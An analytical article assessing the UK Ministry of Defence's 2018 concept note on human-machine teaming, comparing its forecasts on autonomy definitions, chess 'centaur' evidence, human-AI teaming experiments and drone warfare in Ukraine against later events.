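# Human-Machine Teaming (Joint Concept Note 1/18), the UK Ministry of Defence's 2018 forecast of military AI to 2035

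## What the note is and what it set out to forecast

*Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18) is the UK Ministry of Defence's 2018 forecast of how artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics would change war up to about 2035. Its central claim, in paragraph 4.1, is that military advantage will go to the side that best combines people, AI and robots, and that better machines alone will not be enough. The ministry calls this combination a human-machine team, in which people, software and robots work or fight together, each doing what they do best.

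The note is about 60 pages long. Its four chapters cover the economics of AI, the likely evolution of military machines, their effect on combat, and the design of human-machine teams. The ministry calls the machines "remote and automated systems", a term that includes uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles, surface vessels and submarines. The note also covers software that isn't part of a physical machine, and in the preface the ministry expects AI to become increasingly common in command and in cyber operations.

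### The centre and its papers

Staff at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre in Shrivenham, near Swindon, wrote *Human-Machine Teaming*. The centre called itself the UK Ministry of Defence's independent think tank in the ministry's *Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre* (2016), but its independence was limited. It issued the note "as directed by the Chiefs of Staff", the heads of the armed forces, and the ministry's chief scientific adviser shared the foreword with the centre's director.

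*Human-Machine Teaming* was meant to guide the design of future forces and help frame policy on automation and autonomy. It is a concept note, so it describes how forces might operate later, while doctrine sets out how they should operate now. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Futures* page, such concepts look beyond current policy and budgets and cover the next 20 years. A joint concept note therefore does not authorise purchases or set binding rules.

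The note was subordinate to the ministry's *Future Force Concept (JCN 1/17)* (2017), the main concept for the armed forces to 2035 and beyond, and was written to be consistent with the ministry's *Future of Command and Control (JCN 2/17)* (2017), on how commanders direct their forces. Both drew their picture of the world partly from the ministry's *Future Operating Environment 2035* (2015).

The ministry has since withdrawn all three, the parent concept in December 2023 and the other two in September 2025. The note's official page, which gives 18 May 2018 as the publication date, still carried no withdrawal notice in 2026. In September 2025 the ministry also published *Developing Command and Control*, the successor to the older paper on command, and listed the note among the publications underpinning it. The note therefore remains in use, though the listing hardly shows that the ministry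 rechecked each claim. The centre became Defence Futures in July 2024, and the ministry has since restructured it again as Defence Futures and Force Design.

The 2025 paper keeps the note's main idea. It supports using AI tools to help commanders make sense of large volumes of information, but not in every part of command, because the benefits must be weighed against costs and risks such as technical failure and deception. It also calls for people to remain central to command so that they can exercise judgement, uphold ethical limits and take over when the technology fails. Outside the ministry, NATO researchers and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, drew on the note, as did a 2024 guide from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London.

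### A forecast with almost no dates

The authors of the note wanted a long-term view "rather than predicting specific military applications". They also declined to give a timetable. In paragraph 2.3 they expect the capability of remote and automated systems to grow exponentially, as computing did, and conclude from this that nobody can predict the timescale with any confidence. What they offer in its place is a sequence of three overlapping phases:

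- **Augment.** Machines add a little to existing forces. People operate most of them remotely, and the software does narrow jobs such as recognising faces. Surveillance, cyber operations and data processing shift first.
- **Parallel.** Machines work beside older equipment as its equals. They are cheap enough to supply mass, meaning the number of sensors, weapons and vehicles that a force can put on the battlefield. They also collect more data than people can sort unaided.
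- **Supersede.** Costs fall far enough to make some current equipment obsolete, though not all of it. The equipment most at risk is expensive and scarce, moves slowly, needs long supply lines or gives off strong electronic signals.

In the last phase, a force can become obsolete without losing a direct fight. In one of the note's examples, a heavy armoured force runs out of fuel because drone swarms have destroyed its tanker trucks.

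Human-Machine Teaming models the sequence on how aircraft carriers overtook battleships. Between the world wars navies spent most heavily on battleships, nearly tripling their displacement and doubling the range of their main guns, and got a better version of what they already had. Aircraft began as scouts for those guns, then fought alongside the battleships, and by 1941 aircraft carriers dominated war at sea. The comparison gives the order of events but not how fast they will happen. It also covers 27 years, counting from 1914, while the note looks only 17 years ahead.

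Human-Machine Teaming gives one near-term date, in paragraph 2.17. The paragraph covers AI that searches for weaknesses in computer networks, which almost anyone could copy once someone had built or stolen it. The note forecast that this would be a current issue "by 2020 or soon thereafter".

All this limits how anyone can judge the forecast. Its phases overlap and have no start dates, so none can be called late, and much of the text is hedged with "likely" and "may". The claims that can fail before 2035 are mostly about the direction of change, for example that cheap machines will supply mass or that headquarters will shrink. About half of the forecast period had passed by December 2026. The centre's successors have become more cautious about looking so far ahead. In the 2025 paper they stopped at about 2030 and called any concept of command beyond that date "highly speculative", because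 technology would probably overturn their assumptions.

### Narrow AI only

Human-Machine Teaming looks ahead to 2035, and paragraph 5 of its preface limits it to narrow AI, which a footnote defines as AI optimised for specific tasks. Such a tool must be modified before it can do other tasks. The note excludes artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can do everything a human brain can, and do it equally well.

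The second limit follows from this one. Human-Machine Teaming said that its assumptions and deductions "will no longer be valid" when, or if, "we approach the era of artificial general intelligence". Because the trigger is the approach of general intelligence, the deductions could lapse some time before such a machine exists. The note gave no measure of what approaching would look like. It expected the era of narrow AI to last "for some time", and the AI of 2026 has already moved well beyond single tasks.

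### What counted as autonomous

A forecast of how people and machines will share work depends on how it defines an autonomous machine. The lexicon in Human-Machine Teaming takes two definitions from the ministry's existing doctrine.

An *automated* system responds to its sensors by following a predefined set of rules. Anyone who knows the rules can predict the output.

An *autonomous* system understands higher-level intent and direction. It uses that understanding, and what it perceives around it, to choose among several courses of action to bring about a desired state. It does not depend on human oversight, although people may still oversee it. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

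Much of the AI that armies were starting to buy in 2018 fell between these two definitions. Human-Machine Teaming notes in paragraph 2.2 that many advanced AI techniques are unpredictable and cannot explain their decisions. A neural network that picks out tanks in a video does not follow a list of rules that an operator could read, so it fits the first definition badly. It also does not understand a commander's intent, as the second requires.

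Annex A accepts that people use "autonomy" in different ways, and it separates three senses:

- **Tactical and technical.** A system is autonomous if it can do its task without continuous human control. Sophistication is beside the point: even a landmine can qualify.
- **Ethical and legal.** Autonomy means agency and independent decision-making, which the authors thought was arguably a description for sentient beings. No machine has it in the era of narrow AI, since every machine acts because some person set it a task.
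- **Relative.** Autonomy is a matter of degree, and it can differ from one function of a machine to the next. Operators choose how much to hand over, weighing risk against efficiency.

The authors found the relative sense often the most useful, and the rest of the note relies on it. Chapter 4 calls for variable autonomy, which lets operators raise or lower how much a machine does by itself as risk and workload change. The annex also restates the government policy that the ministry did not operate, and did not plan to develop, lethal autonomous weapons systems. It adds that some weapons, such as Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, "are very highly automated".

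### True by definition, in part

Under the strict definition, a weapon is autonomous only if it understands higher-level intent, which makes the forecast harder to disprove. No weapon in 2018 met that standard, and in guidance of September 2017 the ministry doubted that such weapons would exist for many years, "if at all". Every weapon that a narrow-AI force could field was therefore automated, with its task set by a person. That person and the weapon already form a human-machine team of a sort, so on this reading no war fought with narrow AI could show full autonomy beating teams.

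Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on the definition used. In terminal guidance, a pilot picks out a vehicle and software steers the drone onto it for the last few hundred metres. Few definitions would class that drone as autonomous, because a person chose the target. The Israeli Harpy loiters over an area and selects its own target. It looks autonomous under the American definition, which covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, but it is automated under the British one.

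Part of the claim is still testable. In paragraph 3.13, Human-Machine Teaming predicts that advantage will probably lie with the most effective team, and not automatically with whoever has the newest or most expensive algorithm. That prediction would be wrong if forces that took people out of most decisions regularly beat forces that kept them in. But the test works only with a lower bar for what counts as autonomy, such as the American one.

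The definition also fits poorly with the machines the note forecasts. In paragraph 3.16, Human-Machine Teaming anticipates systems that can act on high-level instructions. Its example is an order to go to an area, watch it, report enemy units and otherwise stay silent. This surveillance task would not breach the policy on lethal weapons, but a machine that carried it out well would come closer to the ministry's own description of autonomy.

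### The dispute over the definition

A month before the note came out, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence criticised Britain's definition in its report *AI in the UK*. The committee listed the definitions that eight other governments used and found that none was as demanding as Britain's. Britain's differed most from those of the United States, the Netherlands and Norway, which all depended on whether a person intervenes between launch and attack. It was closer to France's, which counted a weapon as autonomous only if it had no link at all to the chain of command.

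Noel Sharkey, the professor of robotics who supplied that list, told the committee that Britain set the bar for autonomy so high that it was effectively meaningless. But another witness, Major Kitty McKendrick, a visiting fellow at the think tank Chatham House, would not call a system "genuinely autonomous" if it looked for features it had been told to look for, because it was following a predictable program. Even Sharkey thought the Harpy was too simple a computer system to be called autonomous.

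The committee agreed with the critics. It feared that loose language would let Britain drift into increasingly autonomous weapons, and that the country's unusual definition limited its ability to take a meaningful part in international debates about them. It asked the government to convene military and AI experts and align the definition with those of other countries within eight months.

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons and international law, warned in *Lords AI committee*, its response to the report, that Britain could adopt weapons that chose and attacked targets without acceptable human control but still fell outside the definition. Britain could then do this without breaking a promise not to build autonomous weapons. Christian Enemark later made a similar point to Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, writing that the strict definition seems to cover only systems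 controlled by some highly sophisticated AI of the future, and that the ministry presumably has such systems in mind when it gives its assurance.

Article 36 was more hopeful when the note appeared. In *Shifting definitions*, published in July 2018, the group welcomed the third sense of autonomy in Annex A, because treating autonomy as a matter of degree opened a discussion about which functions people must keep. It acknowledged that the ministry had not dropped the old definition, and it advised against rushing to write a new one. It wanted officials to spell out what human control an attack requires.

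Article 36 also credited the change to pressure from campaigners and Parliament, especially the Lords committee. The timing only modestly supports this. The committee reported on 16 April and the ministry published the note on 18 May, but on 1 May the ministry told Parliament that it had "no plans to change the definition" because the United Nations expert group had yet to agree on one. Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2018) reproduces the answer. The annex looks more like room for discussion among officials than a change of policy.

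Ministers kept that position for the rest of the year. In a Lords debate in November (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, 2018), Lord Browne called it "beyond disappointment" that the government was still waiting for the expert talks, which were about to enter their fourth year.

### The claims that events can test

Under the hedges, the note contains a manageable number of predictions that evidence can support or undermine before 2035:

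1. The most effective human-machine team will beat the side that merely has the better algorithm (paragraphs 3.13 and 4.1).
2. People will go on outperforming machines at understanding context for a long time, and the last military jobs to be automated will be those that need judgement and versatility in cluttered places (4.6 and 4.7).
3. Cheap machines will supply mass, change the economics of war and make some expensive equipment obsolete (2.3 and 2.24 to 2.26).
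4. As machines do more for themselves they will depend less on radio links, and jamming will stop fewer of them (1.4 and 2.28).
5. Span of control, the number of people or machines that one person can direct at once, will stay small unless operators can vary autonomy or command a swarm as a single unit (4.10 and 4.11).
6. Armed forces will need decision-support systems, software that sorts data and suggests targets or plans for a person to approve, and headquarters will become smaller and more dispersed (2.8 to 2.13).
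7. Such software may filter information until only one choice looks rational, so that a person's approval is an illusion (4.19).
8. AI will make cyber attacks faster, cheaper and available to less skilled attackers, and only defences that also use AI will keep up (2.15 to 2.17).

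## Why the note expected teams to beat machines alone

The UK Ministry of Defence accepted in 2018 that machines would outperform people at more and more tasks. Its case for human-machine teams mainly concerns situations that a machine's designers did not foresee, and whether someone nearby would be able to take over.

### The argument in chapter 4

The UK Ministry of Defence began with a rule for dividing work between people and machines (paragraph 4.3). A machine can take over a task if people can codify it by defining clear rules, measures of success and features to recognise. How hard people find a task is a poor guide to whether a machine can do it. In 2018, accounting, legal document review and medical diagnosis were proving possible to automate, while waiting on tables and caring for elderly people were proving difficult to automate.

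The ministry left uncertain or ambiguous situations to people because such situations are hard to codify. It reasoned in paragraph 4.6 that machines learn from established data and tend to fail when a problem looks nothing like it. People can draw on skills they already have, and even an imperfect response is likely to work better than a machine that has broken down. In an assault on a building, for example, a soldier may have to judge whether someone holding a gun is a combatant or a child who has picked it up.

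According to paragraph 3.9, an automated system at its limits tends either to fail catastrophically or to call for human help at a moment of high stress. The person called on may not understand the problem in time to act, because they may have been watching a screen for hours, which makes it hard to stay attentive, and because skills fade when automation does the work. The ministry cited the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 as a textbook case and drew a similar lesson from incidents with American automated air defences.

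For these reasons the ministry warned against a policy of "automate what you can, leave the humans to fill in the remainder" (paragraph 4.4). Such systems would be cheap but less resilient, and they would leave people with the kind of monitoring they do badly. The ministry proposed variable autonomy instead, so that operators can hand low-risk work to the machines and keep the ambiguous work. Ideally, operators would spend their time searching for things or looking for oddities, because those tasks hold attention. Software would take on more work when it detected that they were overloaded.

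The argument for teams is weakest where it relies on machines to alert people in time. Paragraph 4.11 requires automatic alerts that leave a person enough time to grasp the situation, decide and act, but paragraph 3.9 describes machines that alert people too late or not at all. The ministry did not show how to meet the alert requirement. It also expected machines to dominate in simple areas that contain only combatants (paragraph 3.12), a large exception to its forecast that teams would beat machines alone.

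### The chess tournament

The ministry's main evidence comes from chess. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament let people enter with any combination of players and computers. Two amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters with their own computers. Paragraph 4.1 quotes the former world champion Garry Kasparov, who concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

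The winners, Stephen and Cramton, described that process in *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). Their American ratings were 1381 and 1685, far below grandmaster level. They usually picked no more than three candidate moves, split the analysis between themselves, and compared the evaluations of several chess programs, known as engines. They knew how each engine evaluated certain types of position, and they sometimes overruled all of them. In a game of the final against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, almost every engine rated a pawn move best. They moved their queen instead, so that Dobrov would have to move his own queen before advancing his central pawns. It also helped that Stephen had already played hundreds of test games with that opening.

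Machines playing alone did badly that year. The purpose-built Hydra computers, running on 16 and 32 processors, did not reach the quarter-finals. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) describes how a grandmaster with a weaker machine outclassed the only remaining engine playing without human help. So in 2005 a team could beat the strongest machines. Kasparov's formula has less support, because one tournament is not enough to tell whether a team won through good process, good preparation or luck.

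By 2007 the teams' advantage was already hard to see. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) describes a qualifying event with 112 entrants, about half of whom let their engines play automatically. An engine playing alone on 32 processors came first. Engines playing alone took five of the ten places in the final, about their share of the field, so human help made no visible difference to who qualified. The 2005 winners' entry, ZackS, came 54th. Still, no engine playing alone had yet won a freestyle final, and many players wanted slower games, which might give people more chance to contribute.

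In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan later used Stockfish 4, a 2013 engine, to check moves from the freestyle events of 2005 to 2008 and from computer tournaments of the same years. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the engine's choice of move, but they did slightly worse than the computers when measured by the size of their errors. So even while teams were winning tournaments, their lead depended on the measure. The economist Tyler Cowen thought teams were generally better over a 90-minute game as of 2008 but were later losing that edge, according to Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big…*.

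People stayed useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players may consult engines and think about a move for days or weeks. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes beating the Russian correspondence champion in 2017 with a move that engines underrated unless they searched deeply. By Edwards's account, such wins became far harder in the early 2020s, when much stronger neural-network engines arrived.

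Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship, played from 2020 to 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from an opponent's clerical error, and the other was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly every game. Excluding such cases, The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reported one ordinary win in the other 120 games. Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) reported that by November 2025 about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments were draws.

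Draws on that scale suggest that having the better human partner now rarely wins a game, but they do not prove that people add nothing, because chess between near-perfect players may simply be a draw. Teams may still have some potential in principle. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh (2024) simulated a team by pairing a program that imitates human players with the superhuman engine Leela, and found a lot of room for the pair to outperform either one. A chess expert could identify only a small part of the situations in which each program had the advantage, and a neural network trained without chess expertise did better at this than the expert.

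An online argument from December 2018 is relevant to how much the ministry could learn from chess. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports the writer Gwern's prediction that no useful pairing of person and machine would last more than ten years, because people would become a liability. A reader objected that games with limited options and full information can't be generalised so easily to all human endeavours. Gwern replied that, in that case, Cowen and Kasparov should not have told people to generalise from such games.

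The 2005 chess tournament is also weak support for the ministry's expectation that teams would beat machines alone in war. Machines alone now have the advantage in chess, so the game supports the opposite conclusion if it is a good model for war, and the tournament was never much evidence if it is a poor one.

### Air combat

The ministry also mentioned AI that "consistently beats Top Gun instructors" in air combat. This was ALPHA, software that defeated American fighter pilots in simulation and needed no more computing power than a Raspberry Pi, a tiny computer that sold for as little as $35. Because ALPHA fought against people, the result cannot show whether a pilot working with ALPHA would do better than ALPHA alone, which is the comparison that matters for the note's central claim. The ministry responded to this air combat result by citing the chess tournament.

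Elsewhere in the note, the ministry seems to have expected little from pilots. In paragraph 2.3 it anticipates uncrewed combat aircraft that operate faster than people can react and fly for longer than people can endure. An air battle away from civilian traffic is also close to the simple, combatants-only setting in which, according to paragraph 3.12, machines would dominate. In that setting, commanders would mainly decide whether using the machines is lawful and worth the risk. This still meets the ministry's definition of a team, though the machines have a much larger role than the commanders.

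### Experiments on people working with AI

Researchers outside the armed forces have tested the general claim far more often. A team can beat its human member without beating its machine. Suppose a person gets 70% of cases right, an AI gets 85%, and the two together get 80%. The AI has helped the person, but the team does worse than the AI would alone. Researchers call the person's improvement augmentation, which is not enough for the team to beat the machine. They reserve "synergy" for a team that beats both of its members working alone.

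In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. They have since built a successor that covers only generative AI, and they report the results of both in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). The effect sizes below are differences in average performance, measured in standard deviations. A minus sign means the team did worse.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
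|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Evidence | 106 experiments, 370 effect sizes | 420 papers, 1,955 effect sizes |
| Team against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two analyses share almost no studies, but both found that teams did better than people alone and worse than the better partner alone. The last figure for 2026 comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI by itself. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank from 0.35 to 0.20. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

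*Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises the 2024 analysis as finding that teams outperformed both partners when people had been better than the AI, and typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI had been better. Teams showed losses in decision tasks and gains in content creation. This is a problem for the ministry because many military jobs are decision tasks, and as machines improve, there will be more of those jobs in which adding a person makes the results worse than the AI's alone.

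The newer figures offer some support for the note. Teams did better on both measures when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is roughly what chapter 4 recommends. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this only as an idea to test in future experiments, because the studies with divided work may have differed in other ways too.

Training may also matter. In paragraph 4.15 the ministry called for frequent, realistic exercises to teach operators the strengths and limits of their AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the experiments behind the 2024 result, gives this some support. Synergy was positive when the AI explained its advice and participants also found out whether their answers had been right, but negative when they got explanations without that feedback. Exercises can provide such feedback, but war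 often will not, because a commander who rejects a suggested target may never learn whether it was real.

People become less vigilant after repeated exposure to accurate outputs, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). This finding supports the ministry's diagnosis more than its remedy. This loss of vigilance is the idle-monitor problem described in paragraph 3.10, and more reliable machines may well make it worse.

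A defender of the note could reply that these experiments measure the wrong thing, because nobody in a typical experiment is trying to deceive the AI. They could add that an AI with a good average score might still lose a battle through one rare failure. The ministry argued largely from rare failures, and it warned that an enemy could fool AI with doctored data, much as experimenters had used stickers to make self-driving cars misread road signs.

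The reply is reasonable, but the one partial test that *Confirmation bias* cites went against it. In 2021 Liu and colleagues gave teams three difficult tasks with examples unlike those the AI had learned from, and the teams did no better than the AI alone. Defence researchers have still kept the claim. Patel, Boardman and colleagues repeat it almost word for word as a premise at the start of *Give us a hand, mate!*, their review of teaming research.

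### How many machines one person can direct

If cheap machines are to supply mass, they will greatly outnumber the people directing them, so the ministry had to ask how many one person could handle. In 2016 its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran trials with the company Qinetiq in which operators handled four or five systems at once, as long as none needed concentrated attention. One person can watch four video feeds from drones circling areas of interest. But an operator flying a single drone through difficult terrain while avoiding threats has no attention left for the other machines and ignores them, intentionally or not.

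Ten operators with four circling drones each can direct all 40 on a quiet day. If an attack endangers one drone per operator, they can direct only those ten, and the other 30 go unwatched. An enemy is likely to cause many such emergencies at once, so a ratio that works in calm trials could fail in battle.

The ministry saw swarms as a way around the limit on how many machines an operator can supervise. Citing a 2004 paper by Lewis and colleagues, it reported that operators could control 80 or more drones if the swarm appeared to them as a single entity. The operator then steers one object, and software works out what each aircraft does. Operators can control more aircraft this way because they give up control of individual ones; their capacity to supervise has not grown. In paragraph 3.13, the ministry wants a person to watch for unexpected behaviour when machines interact, but someone who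 sees 80 aircraft as one object is poorly placed to notice it.

Unreliable automation also reduces the number of machines each operator can manage. According to paragraph 4.18, when each operator has many machines, any drop in reliability quickly destroys trust in the whole system, and operators who distrust their machines have to work harder.

### The premise that AI would stay narrow

This division of labour assumes that machines will go on being bad at certain things. In paragraphs 4.5 to 4.7 the ministry listed them:

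- making sense of unstructured data, such as images, sounds and surroundings
- open-ended analysis, such as predicting what people will do
- coping with new problems, and learning a new task without losing an old one
- dexterous work, such as opening doors, using ropes and ladders or moving debris

The list was already open to doubt in 2018, when the ministry acknowledged that machines were increasingly outperforming people at image recognition. In a footnote, it cited AlphaZero, a program that had learned to play chess at the highest level in four hours solely by playing against itself.

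By late 2026 the third item looked much weaker, because general-purpose language models can switch between tasks on instruction, without modification. In *AutoAnalysis*, for example, Vaccaro and colleagues had OpenAI's models screen 15,495 records, read the promising papers, decide which experiments qualified and extract the results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rechecked the numbers from 30 of the papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. Deciding whether an unfamiliar experiment meets a set of criteria is closer to the judgement the ministry reserved for people than to the sorting it assigned to machines.

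Language models can also predict chess moves, discuss positions and explain their choices, although nobody designed them to search for good moves. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) mapped 84 groups of recent chess studies. They warn that apparent knowledge may come from patterns in the training data, and that a fluent explanation may be wrong or unrelated to how the model chose its move. They also found relatively little research on metacognition, the ability to judge one's own confidence and errors. This gap is serious for variable autonomy, because a machine must recognise its own limits to hand over control in time.

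Better reading and reasoning do not by themselves give a robot the dexterity to get through a blocked doorway, so the prediction about soldiers in cluttered buildings could hold true longer than the rest of the list. The ministry's two categories have held up less well, because the language models of 2026 fall short of general intelligence but do not fit the ministry's definition of narrow AI either.

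## Drones, robots and how much their operators still control

In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence expected machines to first augment existing forces, then work alongside older equipment, and finally replace some of it. By late 2026 drones were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine, and Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults. The forecast about cheap machines has held up well. There is less evidence about who controls those machines, and it gives less support to the claim that human-machine teams will beat machines alone.

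### The price of shooting down a drone

The ministry illustrated the new economics of war with a story that the American general David Perkins told in March 2017 (paragraph 2.24). A US ally had fired a $3 million Patriot missile at a $200 quadcopter from Amazon. The attacker could have bought 15,000 more quadcopters for the price of the missile.

That ratio is a better guide to how long a defender can keep going than to whether the shot was worth taking, which also depends on what the drone would have destroyed. Shahed-type attack drones, an Iranian design that Russia also builds, cost roughly $20,000 to $50,000 each by most estimates. A current Patriot missile costs about $4 million, or 80 to 200 times as much. At the height of the 2026 Iran war, 700 attack drones were taking off each day, according to the UK Government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*. Firing one Patriot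 at each would have cost $2.8 billion a day and used more missiles daily than the roughly 600 Lockheed Martin delivered in all of 2025.

Defenders have therefore looked for cheaper ways to shoot drones down. *The Defence Investment Plan* (UK Government, 2026) describes how the Royal Air Force quickly fitted its Typhoon jets during the Iran war with guided rockets that cost a fraction of the price of the missiles they had been firing at drones. Ukraine uses interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. Russia has responded with faster, jet-powered drones. Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, put the interception rate for these at 80% in December 2026 and called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation", according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026).

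In paragraph 2.28, the ministry warned against defences that cost far more than the threats they stop. It thought lasers might help because each shot is cheap, though they need a lot of power and must stay on the target for some time. Britain now plans to spend £490 million on directed-energy weapons over four years and to put its DragonFire laser on destroyers from 2027. It has also set aside over £750 million for short-range defence against drones.

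### Mass in Ukraine

The British government estimates that Ukraine uses roughly 200,000 drones a month. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or severely wounded by drones between January and late October 2026 (Rushton, 2026). In September, drones accounted for 32,739 of 46,230 Russian casualties, or about 70%. At 200,000 drones a month, that is about one casualty for every six drones used, although many drones carry out surveillance or attack equipment instead.

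These figures come from only one side. Ukrainian officials check each drone strike on video, but units earn points for confirmed hits and exchange them for equipment, which gives them a reason to overstate their hits. Ukrainian tallies can also disagree with each other. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the General Staff's separate count stood at only 3,213, even though it goes back to 2022. The broad finding is more reliable than the exact totals, because drones now cause the vast majority of casualties on both sides.

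Ground robots have also spread quickly, mostly as carriers. Ukraine recorded 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in January and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) reports 31,398 in October. The UK ministry had expected automated deliveries in its parallel phase.

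The tank is the clearest candidate for the supersede phase. Drones can hit vehicles up to 20 kilometres from the front, and a tank near the front is easy to spot and costs far more than the drones that destroy it. The ministry's comparison with battleships also fits the way drones developed. Aircraft improved quickly between the wars partly because civilian manufacturers made most of the early advances (paragraph 2.5), and small military drones likewise grew out of a consumer industry.

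But drones have not replaced tanks as fully as aircraft carriers replaced battleships. Carriers took over the battleship's main job, sinking other ships. Drones now provide much of the firepower that tanks once did, but they are better at stopping an enemy from crossing ground than at occupying it.

### Whether sensors favour the defender

The ministry reasoned in paragraph 3.17 that networks of small, dispersed machines ought to favour defenders. Attackers would hesitate to gather in large groups for fear of losses, and if they attacked anyway they would find only fleeting targets.

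Russia's experience in 2026 mostly fits the forecast. Its assaults now use little heavy equipment and result in many Russian casualties. According to *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026), October was Russia's worst month for personnel losses since the full-scale invasion began, and it lost 2,980 troops on 8 November alone.

The advantage depends on being able to see. When Russian troops attacked in fog towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk on 13 November, Ukraine's drone forces hit 437 soldiers, down from 688 the day before (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*). One day proves little, but a fall of more than a third fits the ministry's warning in paragraph 3.4 that it is wrong to assume everything on a future battlefield will be observed at all times.

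Ukraine's own attacks are harder to fit into the forecast. Drapatyi said in December that Ukrainian losses had fallen by 25% over four months, even though his forces were attacking on two fronts (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine's military losses fell by 25% over past 4 months*). If that is right, an army can attack without ruinous losses. The figure covers the whole army, however, so losses could have risen among the attacking units and fallen elsewhere, perhaps because robots were making more of the supply runs.

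The ministry also predicted that the side that moves first will have an advantage, because it can place its sensors undisturbed and learn what normal activity looks like. Ukraine is a poor test of this prediction because both armies were already watching a largely static front by the time drones became numerous.

### Assaults without soldiers

The ministry expected close assault in cities to be among the last jobs machines would take over, because it demands dexterity and judgement (paragraph 4.7).

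In early November 2026, Russian sources reported that Ukraine had sent 28 armed ground robots against positions near Lyman. Some carried grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons, and others were built to blow themselves up, according to Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. No soldiers went with them, and Russian drones defeated the attack, Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. Axe expects the defeat to matter little because Ukrainian factories are producing tens of thousands of these robots and a later attack could succeed.

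In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had taken a Russian position and several prisoners using only aerial drones and ground robots. The Russians surrendered to the machines, so the robots did not have to search a building or decide whether someone inside was a combatant.

Such attacks are still rare. *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (Farr, 2026) reports that about 19 of every 20 tasks are supply or evacuation in the Ukrainian units that use the most ground robots. The prediction has therefore held so far, though it has rarely been tested.

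### Two ways around jamming

A remotely piloted drone normally sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio, and jamming drowns out those signals. The link is often weakest just before impact, when the drone drops low, hills or buildings block the signal, and the target's own jammer is close. The ministry expected better software to solve this by making machines less dependent on the link (paragraphs 1.4 and 2.28).

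Terminal guidance works as the ministry expected. Once the pilot has marked a vehicle on the video feed, software follows that patch of the image and keeps steering the drone towards it even if the radio link fails. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

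Russian and Ukrainian forces also avoid jamming without AI by using fibre-optic drones. As it flies, each drone unwinds a thin glass cable that carries video and commands. A radio jammer cannot interrupt them, and the drone gives off no control signal for the enemy to trace. Russia began using such drones widely in 2024, and Ukraine followed. The cable adds weight, can snag or break, and limits the drone's range.

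Jamming pushed both armies away from radio control, as predicted, but not always towards independent machines, because some drones are controlled through fibre-optic cable instead. The cable lets the pilot keep full control until impact. Each drone still needs its own pilot, so cables do not help one person direct many machines, which the ministry thought necessary if machines were to supply mass.

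### What the operator still does

A person chooses the target for most of the drones described so far. With remote piloting, by radio or cable, a person also steers the drone all the way. Both sides in the war in Ukraine used small, remotely piloted attack drones daily throughout 2025 and 2026.

With terminal guidance, the pilot still chooses the target, but software steers the last part of the flight. A related method lets software complete a planned mission. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in trucks. Its security service later said that some of the drones had lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. People had already chosen the bases and the types of aircraft to attack.

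Weapons that find and select their own targets are much harder to document. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that the V2U, a Russian attack drone with an onboard AI computer, could search for and select targets by itself. The agency based this partly on captured hardware, which can show what a drone is able to do but seldom whether a person or the drone chose the target in a particular strike. Ukraine also has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as dangerous. The V2U is good evidence that Russia has tried such weapons in combat, but it reveals little about how often they work.

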